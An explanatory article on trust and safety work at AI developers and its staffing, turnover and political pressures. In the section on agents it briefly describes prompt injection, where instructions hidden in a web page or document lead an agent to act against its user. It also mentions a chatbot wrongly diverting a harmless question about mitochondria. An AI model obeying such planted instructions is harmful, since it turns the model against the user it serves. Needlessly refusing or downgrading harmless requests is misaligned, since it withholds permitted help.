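# Trust and Safety Teams at AI Companies: Their Role, Staffing Pressures and Turnover

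## What trust and safety teams do, and how the work differs at an AI developer

Trust and safety teams are paid to prevent and respond to harmful use of an online product. They write the rules for what users may do, look for people who break them, and decide what to do about violations. The work developed at auction sites, email services and social networks. AI developers now employ people to do it too, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They have inherited the same staffing problems: distressing material, responsibility without the final say, layoffs, and short tenures among team leaders.

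The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the field's professional body, uses "trust and safety" for teams that protect users from "harmful and unwanted experiences" (*Introduction to Trust & Safety*). *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, by Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, treats it as the study of how people abuse the internet to cause real harm, "often using products the way they are designed to work". This roughly separates the field from cybersecurity, since someone who sends a threat through a messaging app is using the app as designed and hasn't broken into anything.

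Outsiders mostly know the field through content moderators, who review reported posts. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, insist that most trust and safety professionals do other jobs. Their claim covers only direct employees of technology companies, however, and *Trust & Safety*, an Arizona State University research project based on about 300 job postings, acknowledges that a large portion of the whole workforce works for outside firms.

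### Where the field came from

Administrators and volunteers settled questions of conduct on the bulletin boards and mailing lists of the early internet. Almost no technology company had a dedicated trust and safety team before the early 2000s, according to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*. An early exception was the auction site eBay, which announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" in 1999 that offered escrow and customer support. In 2002 eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a team that tried to catch fraud before the buyer's money reached the seller. Cryst and colleagues explain that "trust" meant users' trust in each other and in eBay.

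Social media made the job much bigger from the mid-2000s. Journalists and politicians argued about removed posts and banned groups, and the teams moved from deleting bad material to writing the policies behind the deletions. Laws also expanded the work. The European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, for example, shielded hosting services from liability only if they removed illegal material quickly once they knew of it. TSPA gives this as one reason some trust and safety teams still sit close to the legal department. Other teams began in an emergency. Maxim, Parecki and Cornett's *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year* quotes an early member of Zoom's team who had no colleague to cover a sick day in the spring of 2020.

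For most of this time companies kept their internal rules secret. According to *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, by Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, they feared for their staff, whom angry users threatened and stalked, and they did not want to show abusers how to get around the rules. That began to change in 2018, when practitioners discussed their work openly at a conference on content moderation. Goldman's *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)* traces the association to that conference series. The *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* followed in 2021, and ISO published an international standard, *Information technology — The safe framework*, in June 2025.

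The standard consists of recommendations. Nobody needs a licence or a particular degree to do the work, so Shulruff and Menking doubt that it yet counts as a profession. Unlike a lawyer or doctor, a trust and safety manager who refuses an employer's instruction cannot cite a professional code and a body that enforces it.

### From the written rule to the closed account

The work starts with the usage policy, the company's written rules on what users may do with its product. On a large platform, according to TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles*, a content policy team writes the general rules and a product policy team adapts them to one product, such as advertising. OpenAI's Product Policy team covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's job listing *Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager* is for someone to write rules for requests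 that look the same from a defender and an attacker. For example, a person who asks a model to find the flaw in a program may want to repair it or exploit it. The manager must give other staff standards they can apply to such requests, and an escalation path (a route to someone with more expertise or authority) for cases the standards do not settle.

At Anthropic, the Safeguards team writes the policy and tests it with outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety, who give the model difficult prompts and review its responses. Before the 2024 US election, the team ran one such test with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to learn when Claude might give voters outdated information, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The problem involved no rule-breaking, and Anthropic addressed it without enforcement, by adding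 a banner that pointed users to a voting-information service.

Engineers and data scientists build the detection systems. Their main tool is the classifier, a model that scores a message, image or account for one kind of abuse. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, and several can run on the same conversation to detect different harms. To detect known images of child sexual abuse, the company compares image hashes, or digital fingerprints, against a database.

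Classifiers miss some abuse and flag some innocent conversations, which is why trust and safety teams need people. *How do Tech Companies Work* (Stamos, 2026), a lecture for Stanford students, uses two standard measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive items that are flagged. In a made-up but plausible example, 100 out of a million conversations are attempted scams. The classifier catches 90 of them, so recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the innocent conversations, or about 1,000. Precision is therefore 90 out of 1,090, or roughly 8%, and a company that banned every flagged user would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve. Raising the score needed for a flag would spare innocent users but let more scams through.

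In an invented case, a customer with a paid chatbot account asks for twenty text messages written as if from a parcel company, each telling the recipient to pay a small customs fee through a link. The customer says the messages are for a phishing drill to test whether a logistics firm's staff will fall for a scam. The fraud classifier flags the conversation because its score exceeds the company's threshold. The system then adds an instruction to the model, which now offers a template with a visible training notice and no payment link. The system also sends a copy of the conversation to a review queue.

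A reviewer opens it the next morning. She works for a vendor, an outside firm that employs reviewers under contract. The policy bans scams but allows authorised security training, and the text could be either. Her guidelines require her to escalate anything that depends on a claim of authorisation, so she passes it to a fraud analyst inside the company.

The analyst looks at the account instead of the conversation. It is nine days old, and its payment card also pays for four others, whose owners have asked for the same parcel messages in other languages. The analyst closes all five because a drill at one firm does not need that many accounts. The customer appeals and attaches a letter from the logistics firm. A second analyst rejects the appeal after finding that the firm's web domain was registered in the same week as the accounts. An investigator then searches for other accounts with the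 same wording, and the policy team considers asking for proof of authorisation before the model writes any drill.

The jobs in this story are real. The analyst described in Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) runs the queue, trains the outside "review partners", checks the quality of their decisions, and reports gaps in the rules to the policy designers. Enforcement can also stop short of a ban. The analyst hired for Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026) will set up what the company calls graduated enforcement: requests for identity documents, access restored on conditions, and appeals that meet legal requirements for automated decisions. If the parcel customer had held one account and one card, asking for proof would probably have been the better first step.

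OpenAI has a team on duty around the clock for the most urgent escalations, according to its *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst*. Companies report child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. Police requests for user data go to legal and law-enforcement response staff. In a law-enforcement referral, the company tells the police about a user on its own initiative, and it has to choose a threshold for doing so.

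The people who work these cases often do not control the decision. Product managers, lawyers and executives all have a say. OpenAI asks applicants for its *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* post to have eight or more years of experience and to be able to "drive decisions across teams without formal authority". The post pays $252,000 to $335,000. Anthropic offers $245,000 to $285,000 for the child-safety post, and warns applicants that they will regularly see explicit material involving minors. These salaries are for people who design and supervise review, while other companies employ the contractors who read much of the queue.

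Organised abuse needs a different method because each message in a campaign can look harmless. OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team looks for new types of misuse and passes its findings to policy and engineering staff, according to OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator*. Anthropic's threat-intelligence staff look for odd spikes in account activity and watch hacker forums. They publish some of their findings in threat reports, and the company publishes its pre-release test results in documents called system cards. Public reporting on platforms began earlier, with Google's 2010 report on government requests for user data.

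### What changes when the product is a language model

People who see a harmful post on a social network can report it, but a chatbot conversation usually has one human reader, who may be the person who wanted the harmful text. OpenAI does take user reports, but the people who would have received the parcel messages never see the conversation that produced them. Detection therefore relies heavily on automated scanning of exchanges that users tend to think of as private. Platforms with private messaging have long had a version of this problem, but at an AI developer it affects nearly the whole product. Anthropic tries to limit the intrusion with a tool that groups conversations into broad topics, so that staff can study trends without reading individual chats. An analyst deciding about a single account must still, at some point, read what the user wrote.

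On a social network, users write the posts and the company hosts them. Stamos calls generative AI tools "creation surfaces" because the company's own product makes the harmful content, and the AI system itself may be the abusive actor. This makes detection harder, because hash matching works on images that somebody has already found and catalogued, so it misses newly generated ones. It also raises a legal problem, because the US law Section 230 protects online services from liability for third-party content, and a chatbot's reply is hard to describe as third-party.

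Because the company's own model writes the text, the company can also prevent the text from being written. It can enforce its rules by training the model to refuse requests, so a large part of enforcement moves into training. Anthropic's Safeguards staff discuss which requests Claude should decline with the people who fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). After release, the Safeguards staff can steer a reply by adding an instruction or, in a narrow set of cases, block it.

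Refusing a request has drawbacks that deleting a post does not. A user in distress who is refused outright may have nowhere else to turn that night, which is why Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, on replies that neither shut the person out nor misread what they meant. A refusal is also a weak sanction, because the user can rephrase and try again. There is normally no case file or appeal, so the company may never learn that it turned away someone with a good reason to ask.

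Many customers are developers who build products on the model and have users of their own. The AI company sees the developer's account but often cannot tell which user sent a given request. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises developers to keep an ID for every call and to consider giving each user an ID, to help trace violations. A developer who lets violations continue can lose access, which also cuts off innocent users. Resellers and cloud partners add further layers. Anthropic's access-controls analyst sets policy for resellers and keeps enforcement consistent with partner platforms, and OpenAI's senior operations analyst may work on cloud deployments or device safety.

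Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, make the work harder still. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude use a computer, its testers concluded that the tool could help people produce and spread spam, and the company built new detection and a switch that disables the tool for suspicious accounts. An agent may also take hundreds of small steps, none of which breaks a rule. Anthropic therefore has a model summarise each interaction and then analyse the summaries together for signs of abuse such as an automated influence campaign. Sometimes the person responsible for the misuse may not be the user. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and the agent follows them against the user's interests, so banning the user's account would punish the victim.

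### The border with alignment and catastrophic-risk work

"Safety" at an AI developer covers at least two kinds of work besides trust and safety. Alignment researchers try to make the model behave as its developers intend, whoever is using it; Anthropic describes its own as working to keep future models helpful, honest and harmless. Catastrophic risk testing, which OpenAI calls preparedness, measures whether a model could give someone serious help with something like a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, and mostly happens before release. Trust and safety teams deal with what people do with the product, and their work mostly begins once it has users.

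By the time someone asks a model for help with a nerve agent, a risk tester has measured how much useful help it could give, and researchers have trained it to decline and perhaps studied whether the training holds up under pressure. A trust and safety analyst then finds the user who keeps asking, reads the account's history and closes the account. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, similarly distinguish "responsible AI", which they place upstream in the design of models, from the operational practice of trust and safety. They add that many of the jobs look alike.

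At Anthropic, trust and safety work overlaps with work on catastrophic risks and model misalignment. The company lists its enforcement analyst jobs under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings there for people to prevent dangerous misuse, including an analyst for radiological and nuclear harms and analysts for financial scams. The nuclear specialist is an enforcement analyst like the others in daily work, but the harm they try to prevent would be catastrophic. Anthropic also has a Safeguards Research Team, set up to study monitoring for both misuse by people and misalignment in models, in close collaboration with the staff who maintain the user policies.

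OpenAI divides the work differently, and some of its teams' duties overlap. Its Product Policy team governs what users may do, while its Model Policy team governs how the models respond. Model Policy belongs to Safety Systems, the organisation that builds and tests safeguards in the models. According to the job listing for OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, the team covers catastrophic risk as well as mental health and teen safety, which are familiar trust and safety subjects. The listing for OpenAI's *Content Integrity Analyst* also includes "mitigating catastrophic risks" in the remit of the operations staff who handle abuse cases within the customer-support organisation. The misuse investigators have advertised for a specialist in AI self-improvement, in OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*.

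The division of this work between teams also changes. Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety that year and replaced the division with Safety Systems, a preparedness team and an alignment team called Superalignment. Yet OpenAI's current vacancies include a department named Trust & Safety, so the function outlived the division or came back under the old name. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), said that the research leads for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Neither OpenAI nor the Financial Times disputed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible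 for those subjects.

Job titles are therefore a poor guide to who has left and what they did. The "head of safety" in Engadget's July 2026 story *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* ran Safety Systems. The analysts who work through ChatGPT's abuse queues belonged to a different part of the company. A change in the leadership of Safety Systems can alter what the models refuse to write without affecting those queues, and a cut to the vendor's reviewers can disrupt the queues while the models' refusals stay the same.

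## What staff say about the work, and why they stay or leave

Researchers have studied content moderators for years but have seldom interviewed the policy writers, investigators and managers who work alongside them. In their April 2026 study, Shulruff and Menking identified three earlier ones with that wider scope. All four rely on what people chose to tell an interviewer, so it matters a good deal who was interviewed.

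Shulruff and Menking spoke to 47 current and former professionals between June 2023 and July 2024. They invited people at in-person events and then asked for introductions to others (snowball sampling). Of the 47, 34 had spent at least ten years in the field, 18 were directors and 12 were managers. Thirteen had worked as content moderators, and 35 lived in North America.

For *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025), Moran, Schafer and colleagues interviewed 20 people from gaming companies, marketplaces and AI platforms, against the background of the 2022–23 layoffs. For *Trust and Safety* (2025), Weigl and Bodó interviewed 19 people, from moderators to executives, including some who did not work for a platform. Denyer Willis's *‘Trust and safety’* (2023), the largest of the four studies, draws on 64 interviews and on observations of a group that brought together staff from different companies.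 Shulruff and Menking acknowledge that they finished too early to capture how generative AI has affected the work, so their interviewees mostly describe older kinds of platform.

### Responsibility without the final say

Corinne investigates reports of abuse. (Shulruff and Menking gave all their interviewees pseudonyms.) If six reports arrive in a day, she has to decide who is in most danger, how long to spend on each case, and whether she is treating the accused user as fairly as anyone else. Chloe recalled requests from women in Saudi Arabia to take down their own posts about driving. She had come to see that keeping such a post online would not change the law and might get the woman killed.

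Several interviewees said that such decisions have no right answer. Sam advised finding the "right way to be wrong". A team that handles millions of cases will make many errors, so it should choose the ones it will regret least, for example by inconveniencing one user to avoid risking physical harm to another. This is sensible, but staff who apply it still know that some of the day's decisions were mistakes.

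The work also has no natural end, because users find new ways to misuse a product and the rules need rewriting each time. "You don't unplug from Trust & Safety," Tanvi said. Cassie's company would have let her take sick leave for her mental health, but she kept thinking that if she didn't look at a piece of material, a lot of other people would see it.

People with this much responsibility often have little power to change the product that causes the trouble. Interviewees told Shulruff and Menking that colleagues saw them as blocking new features, or as a department that spends money without earning any. Weigl and Bodó likewise concluded that staff lack the visibility, resources and authority to do the job properly. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group, goes further in *New 5Rights report exposes how tech companies silence Trust & Safety teams* (2025), saying that executives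 ignore or overrule safety recommendations to protect growth and profit. 5Rights campaigns for tougher rules on technology companies, so it has a reason to put the point strongly, but its account is consistent with the academic interviews. Staff also face a more everyday frustration, according to Moran and colleagues, because the wording of a policy often doesn't fit the case they are applying it to.

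Some staff answer the charge that their team is a cost centre by arguing that it helps the company make money. One of Moran's interviewees called the work a "profit enabler", and another said that Coca-Cola would not want its advertisement next to a white supremacist post. Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, quotes both and doubts that the argument still works. Advertisers left Twitter after Elon Musk cut its safety teams, but by July 2025 there was some evidence that they were returning. Meta's share price reached a record after the company loosened its hate-speech rules in January 2025. The share price is weak evidence, because investors were also betting on advertising growth and AI. Still, it is now harder for a safety manager to argue in a budget meeting that cuts would be commercially disastrous.

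Distance from headquarters makes all this worse. Seema said that when she worked from India, she had three or four hours of overlap with the United States, even if she worked late. The senior leaders were there, and so were the meetings where they made decisions and noticed people worth promoting. She thought staff in Asia had to work almost twice as hard for the same career.

Carolyn said that layoffs hurt every department, but that trust and safety "is usually really gutted". Shulruff had already reported in *Working Conditions* (2024) that repeated layoffs damage team cohesion. This matters more than it might in another department, because colleagues are one of the main reasons people give for staying. Layoffs therefore also weaken the attachment of those who keep their jobs.

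### Threats, distress and conscience

Some staff hide their identities from the public. Harper told Shulruff and Menking that most of her team, herself included, used aliases at work. Her caution looks reasonable given what happened at Twitter. After Musk bought the company, he gave selected journalists internal documents, which they published as the Twitter Files. According to an article in Columbia Journalism Review, staff then received death threats and rape threats, and doxxing (publishing private details such as a home address) forced some of them to flee their homes. They had worried that a hacker or a bitter colleague might leak their names, but had not expected their employer to do it. The article draws on interviews with six Black trust and safety workers. Others interviewed earlier changed their minds about appearing in it.

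The interviewees talk less about distressing material than an outsider might expect. Clinical researchers have measured its effects on front-line reviewers, who see far more of it than directors do. Josh, for instance, said he now sees little bad content and is frustrated by other things. People also differ in what upsets them. Ella found that child abuse material affected her less than it did many of her peers, while Enise grew tired of explicit images and moved on to other work. Corinne argued with managers who thought people with a history of mental illness should avoid graphic material, because she felt her own experience helped her handle it.

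Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026), in *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*, suggest that burnout is often a sign of moral injury. The term comes from research on military veterans and means damage to a person's conscience from committing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe is wrong. An employee at a technology company might suffer it when they know how to reduce a particular harm and the leadership decides not to act. Someone who is laid off may suffer it too, on realising that nobody will carry on the work.

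The idea fits much of what Shulruff and Menking heard, such as "nothing ever changes". But Skeadas and colleagues present no measurements from trust and safety staff, and they call for that research themselves. If they are right, more therapy sessions would have a limited effect, because the company's decisions cause the problem.

### Why people stay

By far the most common reason staff gave Shulruff and Menking for doing the work was a wish to protect people. Claire spoke of a strong sense of justice, and Heather said staff were trying to build "our own tiny utopia". Maisie said she could bear to look at images of abuse if it got a child out of danger, but added that there was nothing heroic about it.

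Many staff enjoy the problems. Rose loves them because they are "basically unsolvable", and Laura described the pleasure of a case nobody had seen before. Others talked about the reach of the work, since one policy change can affect hundreds of millions of people. Amanda found every later job a little boring by comparison and likened herself to an adrenaline junkie.

Staff mention their colleagues almost as often. Josh said his included some of the smartest people he had ever met, who could combine policy, engineering and regulation in one decision. Colleagues can also understand a bad day without having it explained. When the war in Gaza began, Harper's team met every day for three weeks to talk through difficult conversations with customers and make it easier to ask for help.

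Few interviewees mentioned pay, and those who did disagreed about how much it mattered. Jenn pointed out that she worked from home and bought her own snacks and shoes. Interviews are a bad way to find out how much pay matters, because it is easier to tell a researcher "I do it to protect children" than "I do it for the salary". Anthropic's child-safety analyst post starts at $245,000, and pay on that scale probably keeps some people in their jobs.

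The Trust & Safety Professional Association published the first global survey of the field's compensation in 2025. As Shulruff and Menking report, respondents listed several benefits that came with their particular jobs, on top of whatever the company gave everyone:

- support for health and wellness, and extra paid leave for mental health days
- stipends for hobbies or other activities
- subscriptions to services that protect against doxxing
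- flexible benefits for work-life balance

Employees who already spent all day at a screen had little patience for on-screen wellness programmes. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees were also lukewarm about company wellness schemes, partly because they were too busy to use them. Benefits can also go unused when nobody else can take over the queue, as Cassie's sick leave did.

These interviews reveal little about why people leave, because all but two of the 47 interviewees still worked in trust and safety or something close to it. The researchers found their first interviewees at events that people who had left the field were unlikely to attend. The journalist Casey Newton's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (Platformer, 2025) offers a few clues. In July 2025, staff at TrustCon, the professional association's annual conference, told Newton about colleagues who had resigned, stopped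 trying, or taken medical leave for burnout, often as a first step towards resigning. These accounts are second-hand, and they don't show how many people left by choice and how many were laid off.

### Do the teams protect users or the company?

Shulruff and Menking report that a study by Denyer Willis found trust and safety staff to be mainly focused on protecting their companies, and note that their own findings differ.

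No single state keeps order on the internet, so Denyer Willis argues that companies that want strangers to trade with each other must supply the protection themselves. The sociologist Max Weber described the city as both a market and a fortress, with walls that made trade safe and kept some people out. Denyer Willis compares trust and safety teams to those walls, because the teams make strangers willing to deal with each other and decide who and what belongs on the platform.

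For much ordinary work, Denyer Willis's account doesn't conflict with what Shulruff and Menking heard. An analyst who closes the accounts behind a text-message scam protects the people who would have received the messages, and also protects the company from blame. Denyer Willis is explaining what the work does for the business, while Shulruff and Menking asked each person, "Why did you want to work in trust and safety?" Hardly anyone would answer that they wanted to reduce their employer's legal liability.

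Their sampling probably pushed the answers further in the same direction, because people who attend professional events and recommend each other to researchers are likely to care about the field. Both authors work for the Trust and Safety Foundation, a nonprofit devoted to the field, and they showed participants a draft of the paper. Doing so helps protect confidential sources, but it may also discourage criticism. Denyer Willis had the advantage of watching people as well as interviewing them, although people at meetings between companies also tend to speak for their employers.

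A better test would be a set of cases where protecting users cost the company money. Nobody has published one, but some of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees describe how such cases go. Isaiah had believed that the team was pushing society forward, but found this was true only "as long as it benefited the business". Jagan was proud of affecting hundreds of millions of people, but also said, "I'm here as a mercenary." The two studies are consistent if staff are mostly sincere about wanting to protect users and companies let them do so when it also suits the business. That would explain why people who love the work can be so unhappy in it.

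### The charge of censorship

Conservative critics in the United States say that the teams protected neither users nor shareholders, and used their position to suppress opinions they disliked. The charge is serious because a few companies host a large share of public debate, and their rules forbid much that the law allows. These companies removed lawful posts about Covid and vaccines. Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, held hearings on how platforms had discussed removals with the Biden administration. Any government influence over those decisions would also raise a constitutional problem.

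Critics can also quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who said in January 2025 that fact checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. Salon (2025) quotes these remarks in a hostile opinion piece. They carry some weight because Zuckerberg knew the system well. But the fact checkers worked for outside organisations, and Meta had an obvious interest in pleasing a president who was about to take office.

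Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, defends the teams by arguing that only the government, or someone acting for it, can censor protected speech. He says a private company that removes a post is using its own right to choose what it publishes. This is broadly right as a point about American constitutional law, but it won't satisfy someone who objects that a private company has too much power over what people can read.

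Masnick also says that most of the work has nothing to do with removing political opinions. The job listings and case work at AI developers support this, as they often involve fraud, child abuse, account takeovers and suicide risk. Stanford CIS's *Everyone Hates Trust & Safety. Everyone Needs Trust & Safety* says the public wrongly sees these staff as either censors or people with a magical ability to stop bad things online.

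Citron and Penney (2024), in *Empowering Speech by Moderating It*, argue that moderation can protect free expression as well as reduce it. Threats and doxxing silence people, and a platform that tolerates them may lose the speech of those they drive away. They describe a congressional hearing at which a member berated Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, for "shadow-banning" her, or secretly limiting who could see her posts. They say no evidence supported her claim and that former Twitter executives denied it. Jackson similarly finds little evidence of anti-conservative bias across the platforms.

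Staff mostly answer accusations of censorship by describing their motives. Layla told Shulruff and Menking that she had never met a colleague who was there to censor for the wrong reasons. She may well be right, but well-meaning staff can still remove posts they should leave up. Jenn worried that her team would punish people for reclaiming a slur or posting a screenshot of abuse they had received. So the critics are right that these teams remove lawful speech, sometimes by mistake and sometimes because company rules require it. They have much less support for the claim that political bias explains most of these removals.

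### The visa instruction of December 2025

The charge became government policy on December 2, 2025, when the State Department sent all US missions a cable about H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled workers from abroad. According to Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025), citing Reuters, consular officers had to check the résumés or LinkedIn profiles of applicants and the family members travelling with them for work in areas such as misinformation, content moderation, fact-checking, compliance and online safety. WBHM's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing ‘censorship’* adds that the order covered both new and returning applicants and explicitly named trust and safety.

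A job in one of these fields did not automatically disqualify an applicant. BTPM (2025) reports that the cable told officers to pursue a finding of ineligibility if they found evidence that an applicant was "responsible for, or complicit in" the censorship of protected expression in the United States. It built on a policy that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced in May against foreigners who help to censor Americans. But an officer who starts by searching for the words "content moderation" is already treating the job as grounds for suspicion. Bloomberg Government's *US to Boost H-1B Vetting Over Speech ‘Censorship’ Concerns* (2025) quotes a heading from the cable that began "BE ON THE LOOKOUT". An engineer who had spent five years on software for detecting child abuse images would have had good reason to worry about how to describe the job.

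Shulruff and Menking's figures give a rough idea of who was exposed. Thirty-five of their interviewees lived in North America but only 28 came from there, so several had moved from another part of the world, though some of them may now be citizens. The teams recruit abroad because they need people who can read the languages users write in and understand the politics behind a post.

Alice Goguen Hunsberger, head of trust and safety at Musubi, said she was alarmed to see the work "conflated with 'censorship'". *Trump's Visa Ban on Content Moderators Aids America's Adversaries* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) argued that the ban would make it easier for Russia, Iran and China to spread propaganda. The campaign group Issue One (2025) requested the government's records on the ban. Skeadas and colleagues listed the ban among the possible causes of moral injury, because staff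 who saw their work as protecting the public found the government treating them as adversaries.

In July 2026 Masnick reported in Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026) that a federal court had ruled against the State Department, holding that the department was itself engaging in censorship when it singled people out for visa denials because of their speech and associations. The ruling came seven months after the cable, so it cannot have reassured everyone who had to decide in the meantime whether to take a job in the field.

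### "Trust & Safety 2.0"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, has extended the argument to AI developers. In June 2026 he said on a podcast that a leading AI company was dividing its users into "haves and have-nots". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, described this as a new form of censorship. It cited a complaint from paying users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that the chatbot kept moving them to a lesser model when they asked harmless questions, including one about mitochondria.

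This is a fair complaint about a product, but a poor example of censorship, because mitochondria aren't a partisan topic. A filter against biological weapons most likely flagged it by mistake.

In September Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Days later, in a post titled *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*, Sacks (2026) wrote that social media companies had created trust and safety teams to silence conservatives during earlier panics over Russia and Covid. Sacks said the new plan was to "embed unfireable EA minders inside every AI company". EA stands for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Sacks predicted that whenever these people failed to get their way, they would tell the press that the company was endangering humanity,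 and win praise as whistleblowers.

Sacks has the history wrong. eBay had a trust and safety programme in 1999, and the large social networks had moderation teams well before the 2016 election. Sacks also treats two different groups as one. The post linked to an AI Evaluator Forum initiative and was aimed at outside evaluators placed within AI companies, who would have a different job from the analysts working through ChatGPT's abuse queue.

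The post still raises a real question about who would hold such evaluators to account if the company could not dismiss them. Ordinary trust and safety staff have the opposite problem. Those in the interview studies can lose their jobs at any time, and many have watched it happen to their teams. They hardly fit Sacks's description of a layer of officials whom nobody can remove.

### The argument over silence

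In the July 2025 column, Newton asked why so few staff publicly deny the charge if they believe it is false. Meta had weakened its protections against hate speech that year, and other platforms had dropped policies too. Newton had waited more than six months for one leader in the field to resign in protest, write an article or speak on the record. TrustCon had panels on age checks, deepfakes and burnout, but there was no sign of staff organising to demand better from their employers. Newton wrote that the silence looked to outsiders like "unilateral surrender".

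The response was large and divided, and Newton devoted his next Platformer column to it, *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025). A former Meta employee agreed with every word. Hunsberger found the tone adversarial and said this kind of coverage was why staff felt unsafe talking to the press. Another former employee of a large platform said the people at the conference were "the cogs" and that critics should target the executives who had made the decisions.

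Fear was a large part of the answer. Staff worried about being fired, and worried even more that nobody else would hire them, since the biggest employers had all changed their policies in the same direction while jobs were disappearing. Several mentioned the harassment of Roth after he resigned from Twitter. One reader described websites that publish the personal details of people who speak out, and said government departments, including the immigration agency ICE, use them to choose targets. The visa instruction followed less than five months later, so the fear of the government was plausible.

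Others doubted that speaking out would achieve anything. Newton, a journalist, found this painful to hear, but recent history supports it. According to Jackson, Zuckerberg told Trump in a 2020 phone call, "I have a staff problem," because Facebook employees were demanding action on one of the president's posts. Given the labour market at the time, the company needed to keep its employees, which gave them some leverage. Two years later, Meta had laid off many of them.

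Chris Roberts, a trust and safety leader who wrote in a personal capacity, gave a reason other than fear for staying out of public view. Roberts thinks the work succeeds only behind the scenes, where someone can argue for users inside the company and write better guidance for a difficult case. Charlotte Willner, who runs the professional association, had told Newton much the same, that "nobody is supposed to see you". Many staff may stay quiet for this reason, but outsiders can't check, because a company where staff quietly prevent a bad decision looks the same from outside as one where nobody objected.

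The letters came from people who chose to write, so they can't show how common each view is. They do establish that silence is not a reliable sign of consent, because someone with a mortgage, a work visa and a specialised career may object strongly and still say nothing.

### Decline, or a turn to compliance

Citron and Waldman (2026) argue in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that the teams are surviving in a narrower form, with paperwork for regulators replacing the earlier effort to make online spaces healthier. Citron has advised technology companies for years, and Waldman has studied from outside how they turn laws into routines. Both acknowledge that companies have been firing staff and removing safety features, but they reject the idea that the field is collapsing.

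Staff have noticed the same change. Matheus Bevilacqua, who worked at Uber and Zoom, told Newton that teams used to ask how to prevent harm, but now often ask "What's the minimum we need to do" to avoid a fine. Newton compared the likely result to a human resources department, which presents itself as helping employees but mainly protects the company. Much of the change comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires platforms to assess and audit the risks they create.

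One worker at a large platform preferred the new arrangement, arguing that the law sets a minimum and doesn't stop a company from doing more. "The idealism you eulogize did not work," the worker told Newton. Staff at TrustCon also said that new laws had forced their companies to address child safety, belatedly, and that they were now building systems to detect grooming, work that protects users as well as complying with the law. Similarly, the analyst at Anthropic who designs an appeals process to comply with the law on automated decisions gives wrongly banned users a way to regain access.

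Citron and Waldman's worry is more convincing for harms that no law mentions or that are hard to count. Jackson reports a warning that companies under the European rules will favour problems they can measure. An auditor can check that an appeals form exists and how quickly the company responds to appeals, but nobody audits whether a policy manager could still persuade an executive to delay a launch.

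## Changes of safety leadership at OpenAI, 2022 to 2026

Dave Willner became OpenAI's first head of trust and safety in February 2022 and left the post seventeen months later. The closest equivalent posts have also changed hands often since then, and after each exit journalists have asked whether the company still takes safety seriously. The posts covered different work, and the people who left them gave different reasons, or none, but journalists tend to treat the departures as the same event repeated.

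### The first head of trust and safety

Willner started at Facebook in 2008, helping users reset their passwords, according to the biography on Stanford's *Dave Willner* page. He joined the original team of moderators and wrote the company's first systematic content policies. From 2015 to 2021 he worked at Airbnb, where he built the team that wrote its community rules. He then consulted for OpenAI before taking charge of trust and safety there.

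ChatGPT did not exist when he started. OpenAI's customers were mostly developers who reached its models through the API, and they had to register their applications, so the company had a list of who was building what. OpenAI dropped that requirement in November 2022 and said it would look for violations with automated and manual checks instead. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, and anyone with a browser could use the model directly. A team that had mainly dealt with developers now had to write and enforce rules for millions of ordinary users.

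Willner wrote on LinkedIn that he had found it "more and more difficult to keep up" after the launch (Bonk, 2023, *OpenAI’s trust and safety lead is leaving the company*). He wrote that the company was in "a high-intensity phase in its development — and so are our kids", and that he had to put one or the other first. He planned to spend the summer teaching his children to swim and ride bikes, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role*. He made the decision after attending TrustCon, and he also wanted to help smaller companies and people early in their careers. He has since co-founded Zentropi, according to Lawfare's *Dave Willner* page.

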